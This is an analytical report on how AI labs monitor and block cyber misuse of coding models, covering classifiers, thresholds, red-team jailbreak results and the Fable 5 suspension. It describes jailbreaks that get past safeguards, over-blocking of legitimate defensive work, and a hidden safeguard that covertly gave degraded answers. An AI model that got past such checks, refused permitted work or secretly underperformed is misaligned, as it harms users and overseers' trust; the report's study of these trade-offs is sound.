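Such a combination helps only if the probe's score is related to harm as well as topic. A probe that detected only the topic would give a routine security patch the same score as an attack. Anthropic's accounts differ slightly on what the cyber probe detects. The system card says it flags "cyber related" traffic, whereas the summary of the research design says it flags suspicious exchanges. The probe may respond to both topic and harm to some degree.

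### Why two stages save computation

A lab could have a large language model check every exchange, but a checker as big as the main model might double the computing bill. A much smaller checker would cost less but would probably make more mistakes on difficult cases. With two stages, the lab can run the small checker on every exchange and the large one only on those most likely to need it.

Suppose a cheap check on all traffic costs 0.1% as much as running the main model, and an expensive check costs 50%. If the cheap check sends 5% of traffic to the expensive one, monitoring costs 0.1% plus 5% of 50%, or 2.6% as much as running the model. Using the expensive check on everything would cost 50%. The saving depends mostly on how much traffic the cheap check sends on. If a security company used the agent and 80% of its requests needed the expensive check, monitoring that customer would cost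 about 40% as much as running the model.

Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations that the main model already computes to answer the user. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers that process the text from the beginning. Their linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, with almost no extra computation. Retraining only the model's final layer as a detector worked better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. The probes also did well as a first stage of detection, which is how Anthropic now uses them.

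*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its complete system uses 40 times less computation than a single classifier that reads each response together with the preceding conversation. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. Neither figure measures the cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1. Coding work touches on security so often that the cyber probe may pass on a larger share of traffic, which would require more computation.

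A lab also has to train a new probe for each new model, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one model. OpenAI's topic classifier needs its own computation, but OpenAI can use it with different models if it works from text alone.

Both designs can miss misuse because the closer check examines only what the first check flags. The first check therefore has to flag far more content than is likely to be harmful. OpenAI set its topic classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content and left the finer distinctions to the reasoner.

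Labs do sometimes run more extensive monitoring. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a monitor for harmful actions that the model might take on its own initiative, and ran the monitor whenever Astra used tools for a customer. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this came at "significant compute cost". Unlike the misuse classifiers, the monitor is meant to catch harm that no user asked for, such as an agent deleting a customer's database while trying to free up disk space.

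### Where the training examples came from

A classifier learns from examples, so its mistakes depend partly on which examples the lab collected. For its training examples, Anthropic started with cyber exchanges that broke its rules and modified them to resemble the kinds of jailbreak that worried it most. It then repeatedly added attacks generated by automated red teamers, AI systems it runs to test its safeguards.

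The classifiers also need examples of permitted work to learn to distinguish a patch from an exploit. To train its earlier constitutional classifiers, Anthropic started with a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content, and used a language model to generate examples of both.

Anthropic gave extra weight to long agent tasks, reasoning that they make widespread abuse possible. A person has to act on a chatbot's answer before it does any damage, and that person's time limits the number of victims. An agent does the work itself and can start on another target when it finishes. The GTG-1002 campaign worked largely this way.

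Part of the reason is probably technical. A short chat fits on a page, but a long agent session may contain thousands of lines of code, error messages and command output, with the evidence of misuse scattered among them. A classifier trained mainly on short chats would have had few examples of this kind to learn from. Legitimate sessions can contain the same scripts and login tokens as harmful ones, so the training data also needs many long, harmless sessions.

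OpenAI tested its monitor's topic classifier on a sample designed to represent real traffic, with automatically generated labels marking each item as cybersecurity or not. It tested the reasoner on deliberately hard cases. Some were successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and others fell near the boundary between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Scores on these cases help engineers find weaknesses, but they understate the reasoner's performance on ordinary traffic, where most decisions are easier.

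### Training the model to refuse

Labs also change how the model itself responds. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk work, to give partial answers on high-risk work, and to refuse harmful actions or steer the user away from them. In the partial answers, which OpenAI calls "safe completions", the model helps as much as it can while leaving out the high-risk details.

When the developer asks for her exploit, a safe completion might explain the flaw, confirm that the installed version is affected and describe how to upgrade. That may be enough to persuade her manager, but it would be less useful to a penetration tester whose client wants proof that an intruder could get in. If either asked the model to use the exploit to steal data from another company, the model should refuse because that would harm a third party.

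A trained response has some advantages over a classifier's block. The model can decline a single step in a long job, explain what it won't do, suggest a safer alternative and continue with the rest. A classifier can only interrupt the work. But a lab can retrain a classifier in response to a new kind of attack without changing the model, and changing the model could make it worse at ordinary coding.

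OpenAI tested the training on examples it had kept out of the training data. It combined real user requests with artificial ones covering situations that are important to its policy but rare in practice. The tests included single chats, longer conversations, agent tasks, and attack and defence scenarios based on MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. GPT-5.3-Codex followed the policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex and slightly less often than the general-purpose GPT-5.2. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was more helpful with legitimate cyber work.

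An agent could run a harmful command and then end with a refusal, so OpenAI's agent tests for GPT-6 Astra assess the model's actions as well as its final response. In these tests, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising possible harm and avoiding harmful actions. The tests cover many subjects besides cybersecurity, and OpenAI ran them without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in its products.

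### A stricter boundary for flagged users

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. For example, Astra might explain a flaw in detail to an unflagged developer but give a flagged user only general advice in response to the same request.

This gives the model information it could not get from the conversation. If a user who asks for a list of the services on a network had tried to obtain malware the day before, a cautious answer would make more sense. The stricter boundary also lets OpenAI restrict an account it has doubts about without banning it.

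However, a mistaken flag affects more than one request. Security researchers often ask about attacks, so they are more likely than other developers to be flagged by mistake, and Astra would then give them less help with work it would do for other people. Across its safety tests, OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones, but those combined results do not measure how the stricter boundary affects researchers flagged by mistake.

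### Anthropic's test of malicious use of Claude Code

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test of how the model responds to malicious requests in Claude Code. The test has 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware, code for denial-of-service attacks, and software for monitoring people without their consent. Another 61 prompts describe dual-use or benign work that Claude should do, such as running network reconnaissance tools, checking websites for vulnerabilities, and analysing the output of a penetration test.

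Anthropic ran each prompt ten times, for 1,220 runs per model. The models had Claude Code's standard tools and instructions but not the extra safeguards that Anthropic may use in its products, so the results mainly reflect the models' training.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and benign requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
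| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse in about 59 of the 610 malicious runs and failed to help in about 10 of the 610 permitted ones. Fable 5.1 is the same model, so these figures also describe how it would behave without its classifiers. Failing to refuse nearly one in ten malicious requests would be poor protection on its own, which helps explain why Anthropic adds classifiers.

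Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests and completed the most permitted ones, which would fit a trade-off where training a model to refuse more also makes it refuse more legitimate work. Anthropic saw this with Sonnet 5, which refused malicious Claude Code requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The trade-off isn't fixed, however, since Mythos 5 refused malicious requests as often as Sonnet 5 and completed more of the permitted work.

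Small differences in the table mean little. A model that accepts a request once will often accept it again, so the ten runs of a prompt are not independent. A single prompt accounts for 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the 0.4-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5. Opus 5's deficit of about seven points corresponds to roughly four prompts, which is more substantial but still depends on which prompts Anthropic chose.

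In another test, Anthropic gave the models 112 harmful tasks to carry out through a computer's screen or command line. The tasks involved surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Opus 5 did best of the four models, refusing 93.75%, although it had done worst in the other test. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%. A model that refuses reliably in one product, or on one kind of harm, may not do so elsewhere.

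A model's instructions also affect its behaviour. In Anthropic's general safety tests, which covered 16 policy areas, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests when it had no standing instructions, and to 99.53% with the instructions used on Claude's consumer website. A company that builds its own coding agent on Anthropic's model writes its own instructions, so its agent may not refuse as often as Claude Code does.

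Long conversations are a further difficulty. Anthropic's policy experts reviewed test conversations on a range of harms and found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. Anthropic did not consider these problems widespread, but they are relevant to coding agents, whose sessions can be far longer than the conversations in a typical safety test.

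The results in the table date from September 2026, so they do not cover Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November with a new system card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews that card.

### Why the model and the classifiers draw different lines

In the Claude Code test, Anthropic wanted the model to do some work that Fable's classifiers should block, so the model's training permits more than the public product does. One example of such work is checking a website for vulnerabilities, which may amount to penetration testing, a use Anthropic puts in its high-risk class.

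Anthropic can sell one model as both Fable and Mythos because it uses classifiers, rather than trained refusals, to block penetration testing. Once it loosens the classifiers, the model will help with that work. If Anthropic had trained the model to refuse all high-risk work, it would have needed a second version for security professionals. OpenAI also treats Astra's users differently, but it does so by adjusting a boundary within the model.

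When legitimate security work is restricted, the cause is therefore more likely to be a classifier than a trained refusal. The *CyberDualEval* results also suggest this, since almost none of the closed models' refusals came from the models themselves.

### What the layers cannot see

Several layers help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose the model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and a classifier also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. But if a request is hard to judge because the conversation omits an essential fact, both layers lack that fact, and so would a third layer that reads the same conversation.

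The most important missing fact is who owns the target. The developer in the example calls the machines "our staging servers", and the agent can see their addresses. If the same addresses appear in the project's configuration files, that suggests whoever wrote the project uses those servers. This is useful evidence, but someone who stole the project would have the same files. Neither the probe nor the reasoner can establish whether the company owns the servers or has given the developer permission to test them.

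Trained refusals and classifiers also can't detect what happens after the model has finished. A developer who receives an exploit may show it to her manager on a test machine, or copy it to a laptop and use it against someone else. In most of its 2025 cases, OpenAI couldn't see what happened afterward either.

Checks outside the live conversation can fill some of these gaps. Besides its classifiers and the model's training, Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring, which examines activity separately from the live decision to block it. OpenAI keeps a record of risk for each account, but when another company builds a product on OpenAI's models, thousands of people may share that company's account. OpenAI lets such companies attach a "safety identifier" to each request, so it can trace risky behaviour to one end user and act against that person without cutting off everyone else.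 The identifier shows which requests came from the same user, but OpenAI needs other evidence to find out who that user is and which systems they are allowed to test.

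## Setting the blocking threshold

A classifier gives each request or response a score, and the lab chooses the blocking threshold, the score above which it blocks the content or sends the request to a less capable model. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also disrupts more developers whose requests are permitted. A better classifier can separate harmful requests from permitted ones more cleanly, but as long as their scores overlap, the lab has to decide how many mistaken blocks it will accept to stop one more attack.

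OpenAI published recall and precision figures for the monitor it released with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Anthropic has written more about why it deliberately blocks some harmless requests. That policy came under pressure in June 2026, when the US government intervened three days after Fable 5 launched.

### OpenAI's monitor on difficult cases

OpenAI tested whether its safety reasoner, the second stage of the monitor, could separate harmful actions and high-risk dual use from everything else. It reported results separately for users' prompts and the model's responses. The last column of the table converts precision into the number of wrong flags for each right one. For prompts, 62.9% of flags were wrong and 37.1% were right, or about 1.7 wrong flags for each right one.

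| What the monitor judged | Recall | Precision | Wrong flags per right flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | about 1.7 |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | about 3.1 |

The monitor missed about two in nine harmful prompts and one in nine harmful responses. Responses may be easier to recognise because they contain the code or instructions themselves, while a prompt can be vague about what the user wants. OpenAI wrote that it had prioritised high recall over precision, so the monitor would sometimes block low-risk work.

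OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty, so these results do not mean that developers should expect three mistaken blocks for every correct one. The jailbreaks in the test set would lower recall, and the borderline dual-use requests would lower precision.

Precision also depends on how much of the test set was harmful. OpenAI did not publish that share, but its results show that it cannot have been much above 26%. If 100 of 1,000 test responses had been harmful, the monitor would have caught about 89 of them and wrongly flagged about 280 of the other 900, a false positive rate of 31%. If 263 had been harmful, the monitor would have had to flag almost all of the 737 permitted responses to have a precision of 24.1%.

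Nobody could sell a coding agent that interrupted 31% of ordinary requests. In practice, the topic classifier lets most programming requests through before they reach the reasoner. Real traffic also contains easier cases than the test, which should make the false positive rate much lower, but misuse is much rarer, which lowers precision. The published figures do not show which effect is larger.

Recall for the whole system could also differ from the figures in the table. If the topic classifier passed on 90% of harmful content and the reasoner caught 88.8% of that, the system would catch about 80%. The classifier probably misses less than 10%, since a request for an attack is usually easy to recognise as a cybersecurity request. Checking both the prompt and the response gives the monitor a second chance to catch harmful content, though a disguise that works on one may also work on the other.

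Determined attackers are harder to catch than a fixed set of examples. OpenAI hired testers who spent 2,151 hours looking for content that the reasoner should have blocked. They sent in 279 reports, and experts confirmed 132 of them. In a separate campaign of 1,375 hours, testers found six universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that worked on all six forbidden requests OpenAI had chosen. The British government's AISI developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts at each request, that jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had other layers of protection and planned to fix the gaps.

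False positives can also make a system less secure. OpenAI lists limited precision among the remaining risks of its safeguards because false positives fill the queue for automated and human review and can delay the discovery of a real attacker. A lab that lowers its threshold without hiring more reviewers may flag more attacks but take longer to act on them.

### When misuse is rare

Suppose a lab monitors a million coding sessions, 1,000 of them harmful, using a classifier with a recall of 88.8%. The classifier catches 888 of the harmful sessions and misses 112. The number of wrong flags depends on the false positive rate, which is the share of the 999,000 permitted sessions that the classifier flags.

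| False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 888 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 888 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 888 | 100 | 90% |

The general formula behind these figures is:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here r is recall, b is the base rate and f is the false positive rate. When misuse is rare, 1 − b is close to 1, so precision depends mostly on how rb compares with f. In the first row of the table, f is ten times b. Even perfect recall would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, because there would be 1,000 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Engineers who want much better precision have to reduce f.

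Precision across all flagged sessions can obscure how many false positives a lower threshold adds. Suppose the lab starts from the second row and lowers the threshold, raising recall to 95% and the false positive rate to 1%. It catches 62 more harmful sessions and wrongly flags 8,991 more permitted ones, or about 145 for each additional catch. That may be worthwhile if the 62 include an attack on a hospital network, but it is harder to justify if they are clumsy attempts that would have failed anyway.

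The base rate in the example is invented, and the real one may be much lower. With 100 harmful sessions in a million instead of 1,000, precision at a 1% false positive rate would fall below 1%. The rate also differs between groups of users. Attackers are probably more common among new accounts paid for with stolen cards than among accounts at a bank that has used the product for two years, so the same threshold would give different precision for each group.

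Long agent sessions are more likely to trigger a false positive, because a monitor may check every prompt, command and response, and any check can be wrong. If each check has a false positive rate of 0.01% and a session includes 200 independent checks, about 2% of harmless sessions will contain at least one wrong flag. A developer who leaves an agent working all afternoon is therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged than someone who asks a few short questions, even if their work is equally harmless.

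### Anthropic's safety margin

Blocking a request can make sense even when it is probably harmless. Let p be the chance that the request is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful request through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking costs less on average when:

p > B / (B + M)

If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a mistaken block, the lab should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. About 99 in 100 of the requests just above that threshold will be harmless. No lab can reliably estimate the harm from a missed attack, but a more capable model can do more damage, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Blocked users lose less if they are offered an answer from a weaker model, which is another reason to lower it.

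Anthropic applies similar reasoning without the formula. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and allows only those that look very clearly safe. The margin catches some attacks that look more innocent than they are. It also limits what an attacker gains from a weak jailbreak. A technique that gets a slightly suspicious request past the classifier may unlock only work inside the margin, which Anthropic would have allowed if it could have distinguished it from an attack. An attacker needs a stronger technique to reach the work that Anthropic most wants to block.

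Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. Anthropic considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. According to The Hacker News, the cyber classifier covered offensive work generally, including reconnaissance and movement through a network, and Anthropic had tuned it conservatively to release the model quickly.

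Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts every fallback to another model, including those Anthropic intended, so the share of sessions with a mistaken fallback can't be higher. It seems to cover the biology safeguards as well as the cyber ones. In the invented example of a million sessions, a 5% rate would mean 50,000 sessions with a fallback, and at least 49,000 of them would involve no attacker. Some of those would be authorised penetration tests, which Anthropic meant to block.

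The rate also varies widely between users. Someone who uses Fable 5 to edit essays may never see a fallback, while a developer who builds login systems may see them often. The average dates from before July, when Anthropic added a classifier that flags harmless coding requests more often.

Tests before the release suggest that, in exchange, Anthropic got a model that is harder to misuse. The safeguards stopped every offensive task when the tester did not try to evade them. SC Media reports that an automated attacker, which had up to 400 turns and could go back and retry after a block, succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. The Hacker News reports that an outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that Fable 5 did not comply with any of the partner's single-turn harmful requests.

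The wider margin may account for only part of the drop from 56.6% to 5.4%, since Fable 5 also had other new safeguards. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple, and some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the margin by arguing that there would have been no general release without a fallback rate of about 5%, so a 1% rate was never possible. That seems right for launch day. But if Anthropic accepted more false positives to release the model sooner, it could instead have waited and improved the classifiers. Most developers would probably have preferred a restricted model in June to a less restricted one in September, though those whose work it kept blocking might have preferred to wait.

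### The suspension of Fable 5

Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The US government learned of their report and applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department used national security controls that barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

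The government was concerned because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share abilities that Anthropic had judged safe for the public only behind strong safeguards. If someone could get past those safeguards within days, a foreign attacker might gain the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few trusted partners.

Anthropic replied that the technique had not unlocked those skills, because it had found that weaker models could produce the same results. It described the behaviour as a borderline case that the safeguards blocked only out of caution. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who said that Anthropic was not paying her, similarly called the behaviour in the report "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison, 2026).

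The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the published incident did little harm, but weaker evidence about the technique, because it covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. A flaw that no other model could find would have been a better test of whether the technique exposed the abilities that worried the government. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the same Commerce Department, later tested the safeguards from before and after the incident. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

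The suspension also took the model away from defenders. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reported that roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the suspension. They argued that it disarmed network defenders while Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model. Suspending the model blocked every request, harmful or harmless, which is a much larger version of the trade-off a lab makes when it sets a blocking threshold.

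Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report. It blocks the specific technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the information that gets through in the rest may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's recall figures, which cover many kinds of request. The government approved returning Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1.

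Anthropic said that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it did not say how much more often. It had accepted these additional false positives to stop a technique that, by its own assessment, gave attackers nothing new. That decision would be difficult to justify by the harm the technique could do, but it is easier to understand as a way to get the model back on the market. Anthropic also had a reason to keep a wide safety margin, because a missed request could now lead to another suspension even if the output was harmless.

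### A scale for jailbreak severity

The dispute was partly about how serious the bypass had been, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure this. Anthropic responded by drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

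An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large gain in speed for experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
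| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn the technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines the provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy and widely known it is. The assessor can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because of a single very dangerous result, such as a critical new flaw in widely used software, because the lab has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

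Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in prompting AI models. A jailbreak that only a patient prompting specialist can reproduce may still give expert hackers a capability they have never had. Another may work for anybody but produce nothing beyond what a free scanner would find.

By Anthropic's account, other models could produce the same results, so the Amazon report would probably score CJS-0 on the scale. An official who suspected that the technique would also work on harder targets would score it higher for capability gain. The scale would not have settled that disagreement, but both sides could have used it to identify which test to run next.

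Anthropic's decision to train a new classifier also fits the scale poorly. A lab that followed the scale strictly would save its quickest and most disruptive fixes for the top levels, where Anthropic promises to start work on countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. Such a lab would leave a CJS-0 technique alone, or fix it when doing so would not block more harmless work. The government has not said it will accept a lab's score, and the labs that wrote the draft have an interest in keeping scores low. The rule against lowering a provisional level offers some protection, but an assessor can still choose low numbers at the start.

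### Block rates since July

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks in stages. In August, it first narrowed the safety margin of Fable 5's biology classifier, and fallbacks on biology requests fell by about 85%. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, brought a similar change to cybersecurity.

In one test of its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and kept those that a language model judged purely defensive, such as writing secure code, patching known flaws and responding to an incident. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. It blocked searches for vulnerabilities in source code less often than Fable 5 and about as often as Opus 5, as expected, since the rule allows such searches on both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

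Anthropic never meant to block defensive coding on any of these models, but Fable 5.1 blocks more of it than Opus 5 because Anthropic chose a wider margin for the more capable model.

Both samples contain only requests related to security. They show how the models compare on that work, but not what share of all coding sessions end in a block. Anthropic drew the vulnerability-finding sample from traffic its monitoring probes had flagged, so it excludes requests the probes missed.

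Comparisons over time also depend on what counts as a false positive. In June, Anthropic called blocks inside the margin a kind of false positive. In the account of Fable 5.1, it defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". A deliberate block on a probably harmless request could therefore count as a false positive under the first description but not the second. The total number of blocks is a cruder measure, but it does not depend on the definition.

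Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Pogorelec, early testing in Claude's chat product, Claude Code and Cowork found about 55% fewer blocks overall than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those two categories made up all the blocks, cybersecurity accounted for roughly three quarters of them on Fable 5.1.

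Two successive cuts of 60% would leave 16% of the original blocks. A developer whom Fable 5 interrupted 25 times a month would see about four interruptions with Fable 5.2. This estimate is rough because the first reduction applied to some users and the second came from a different set of early tests.

Fewer blocks are an improvement only if the lab still catches the attacks. In the earlier example with a 1% false positive rate, the classifier raised 10,878 flags, of which 888 were correct. If a new classifier removed 60% of the flags, all of them wrong, precision would rise from 8% to about 20%. If it removed correct and wrong flags in equal proportion, precision would stay at 8% and the lab would miss 533 more attacks.

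Anthropic's tests give some reason to think that Fable 5.1 was closer to the first case. Its classifiers caught every harmful cyber request in one test, though a perfect score can't reveal small differences between models. Anthropic also reran its automated attacker on a revised set of tasks, including ransomware, data theft and exploitation of known flaws, and found Fable 5.1 about as resistant as Fable 5.

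Outside testers found no serious weakness. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, but did not get a complete working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, its testers did get one, but a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek information in 200 harmful or dual-use conversations, and it got useful answers in two, both dual-use.

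Anthropic describes Fable 5.2's safeguards as equally robust. The reduction in blocks from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came partly from a change of policy on source code, so it does not show that Anthropic's classifiers became 60% more accurate. But defensive coding was always permitted, and blocks there fell sharply with no visible loss of resistance, which suggests that the original classifier was less precise than it needed to be.

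### The cost in ordinary work

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so the difference between their scores on ordinary tasks gives an estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports a gap of 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents complete tasks through a command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards, and according to paddo, the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

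The weaker model may still finish a task after a fallback, so the 5.1 points measure only lost successes, and the classifiers may have interrupted more tasks than that. The figure also applies to only one demanding benchmark. It would overstate the loss for someone who mostly asks for changes to a web page, and might understate it for someone who manages servers all day.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports an earlier example of the same effect on Agents' Last Exam, another test of AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it, and the combined score was 22.0%. If the combined score is a simple weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, three times the upper limit that Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions. The diversions lowered the overall score by less than one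 point, assuming Fable 5 would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest.

Customers can also respond to blocks by leaving. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the interventions. Some of them may move to a model with weaker safeguards, where the lab with the strict threshold can no longer monitor them.

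## Responding to a flag and verifying users

The harm from a false positive depends on how the lab responds to the flag. A refusal affects one request, while an account ban stops all of the user's work with the product, including work unrelated to security. Labs also use several responses between these extremes.

| Response | What the user experiences | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines the request or part of it | The refused step, though the rest of the job may continue |
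| Extra check | The answer arrives late | Time, sometimes on every request |
| Fallback | A weaker model answers | Quality, especially on hard tasks |
| API error | A program that calls the model gets an error code | A failed job, possibly halfway through an answer |
| Temporary loss of access | Requests fail for several days | Several days' work, possibly for a whole company |
| Account ban | The account stops working | All access, until the lab reverses the ban |

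In a long agent session, a fallback model may also make mistakes that the user or the stronger model has to find later.

### Rules for Codex, the OpenAI API and Claude

In Codex, a suspicious request may go through an additional automated check. Codex shows the response if the check clears it and may withhold it otherwise. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about the check does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

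When OpenAI introduced these checks with GPT-5.6, some of them could cover a whole account. If a user had recently sent many requests that looked risky, OpenAI could check every request from that account to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including harmless ones. These account-wide checks were temporary, but new flags extended them. Users who did not want to wait could send the request to GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, and OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models without telling the user. Account-wide checks and the Luna option do not appear in OpenAI's later rules, so it is unclear whether either still applies.

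Codex may also reroute a request to a fallback model, which OpenAI still listed as a possible response in late November. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) told developers who suspected rerouting to check the program's output for the model's name. He also recommended Codex's feedback command, because OpenAI uses the reports to tune its classifiers.

When Codex blocks a request, OpenAI advises the user to narrow it, ask for a defensive result and leave out exploit details that the result does not need. It adds that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed. If Codex keeps blocking clearly harmless or authorised work, the user can send OpenAI support the exact message, the time and a short description of the task.

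OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers API use of models that the company rates High or Critical. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may suspend access, and requests then return a "cyber_policy" error. A customer who thinks the suspension is a mistake can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

If a company sends a safety identifier for each user, OpenAI may suspend a single user after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole company's access.

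OpenAI treats customers with zero data retention differently. It does not keep their prompts and outputs after answering, and it may block single requests as well as suspend access, probably because it cannot study the content later. These customers get the same "cyber_policy" code for a blocked request. The code can arrive after part of the answer has appeared, so a program needs to discard any incomplete output, such as a partial file, when it receives the error.

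Most products running Anthropic's Fable models visibly pass flagged cyber requests to a weaker model. Other Claude models may block them. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reproduces a block message from Claude Code. The message cited Anthropic's Usage Policy, linked to an application for looser safeguards, and suggested editing the last message, starting a new session or switching models. A developer flagged by mistake could at least tell from it what had happened and what to try next.

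Account warnings can be harder to answer. The complaint *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* came from a Codex user who could not tell from the email which activity had triggered the warning. A lab has a reason to withhold such details, because they would also help an attacker avoid the next flag. But an innocent user cannot explain activity that the lab has not identified, which is one reason for a person to review the evidence before a suspension or ban.

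### Visible and hidden safeguards

Anthropic briefly used a safeguard that users could not see. It launched with Fable 5 in June 2026 and covered requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. When it detected such a request, the model gave an answer that Anthropic had deliberately made less effective, without telling the user. The cyber safeguards were separate and visible from the start. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had disclosed the hidden safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

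Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

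*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what gets past it, so it would have needed more time to make one robust. With a hidden safeguard, it could target requests more narrowly, release the model sooner and cause very few false positives. After Anthropic reversed the policy, flagged requests of this kind visibly fell back to Opus 4.8, and the API returned a reason for the refusal.

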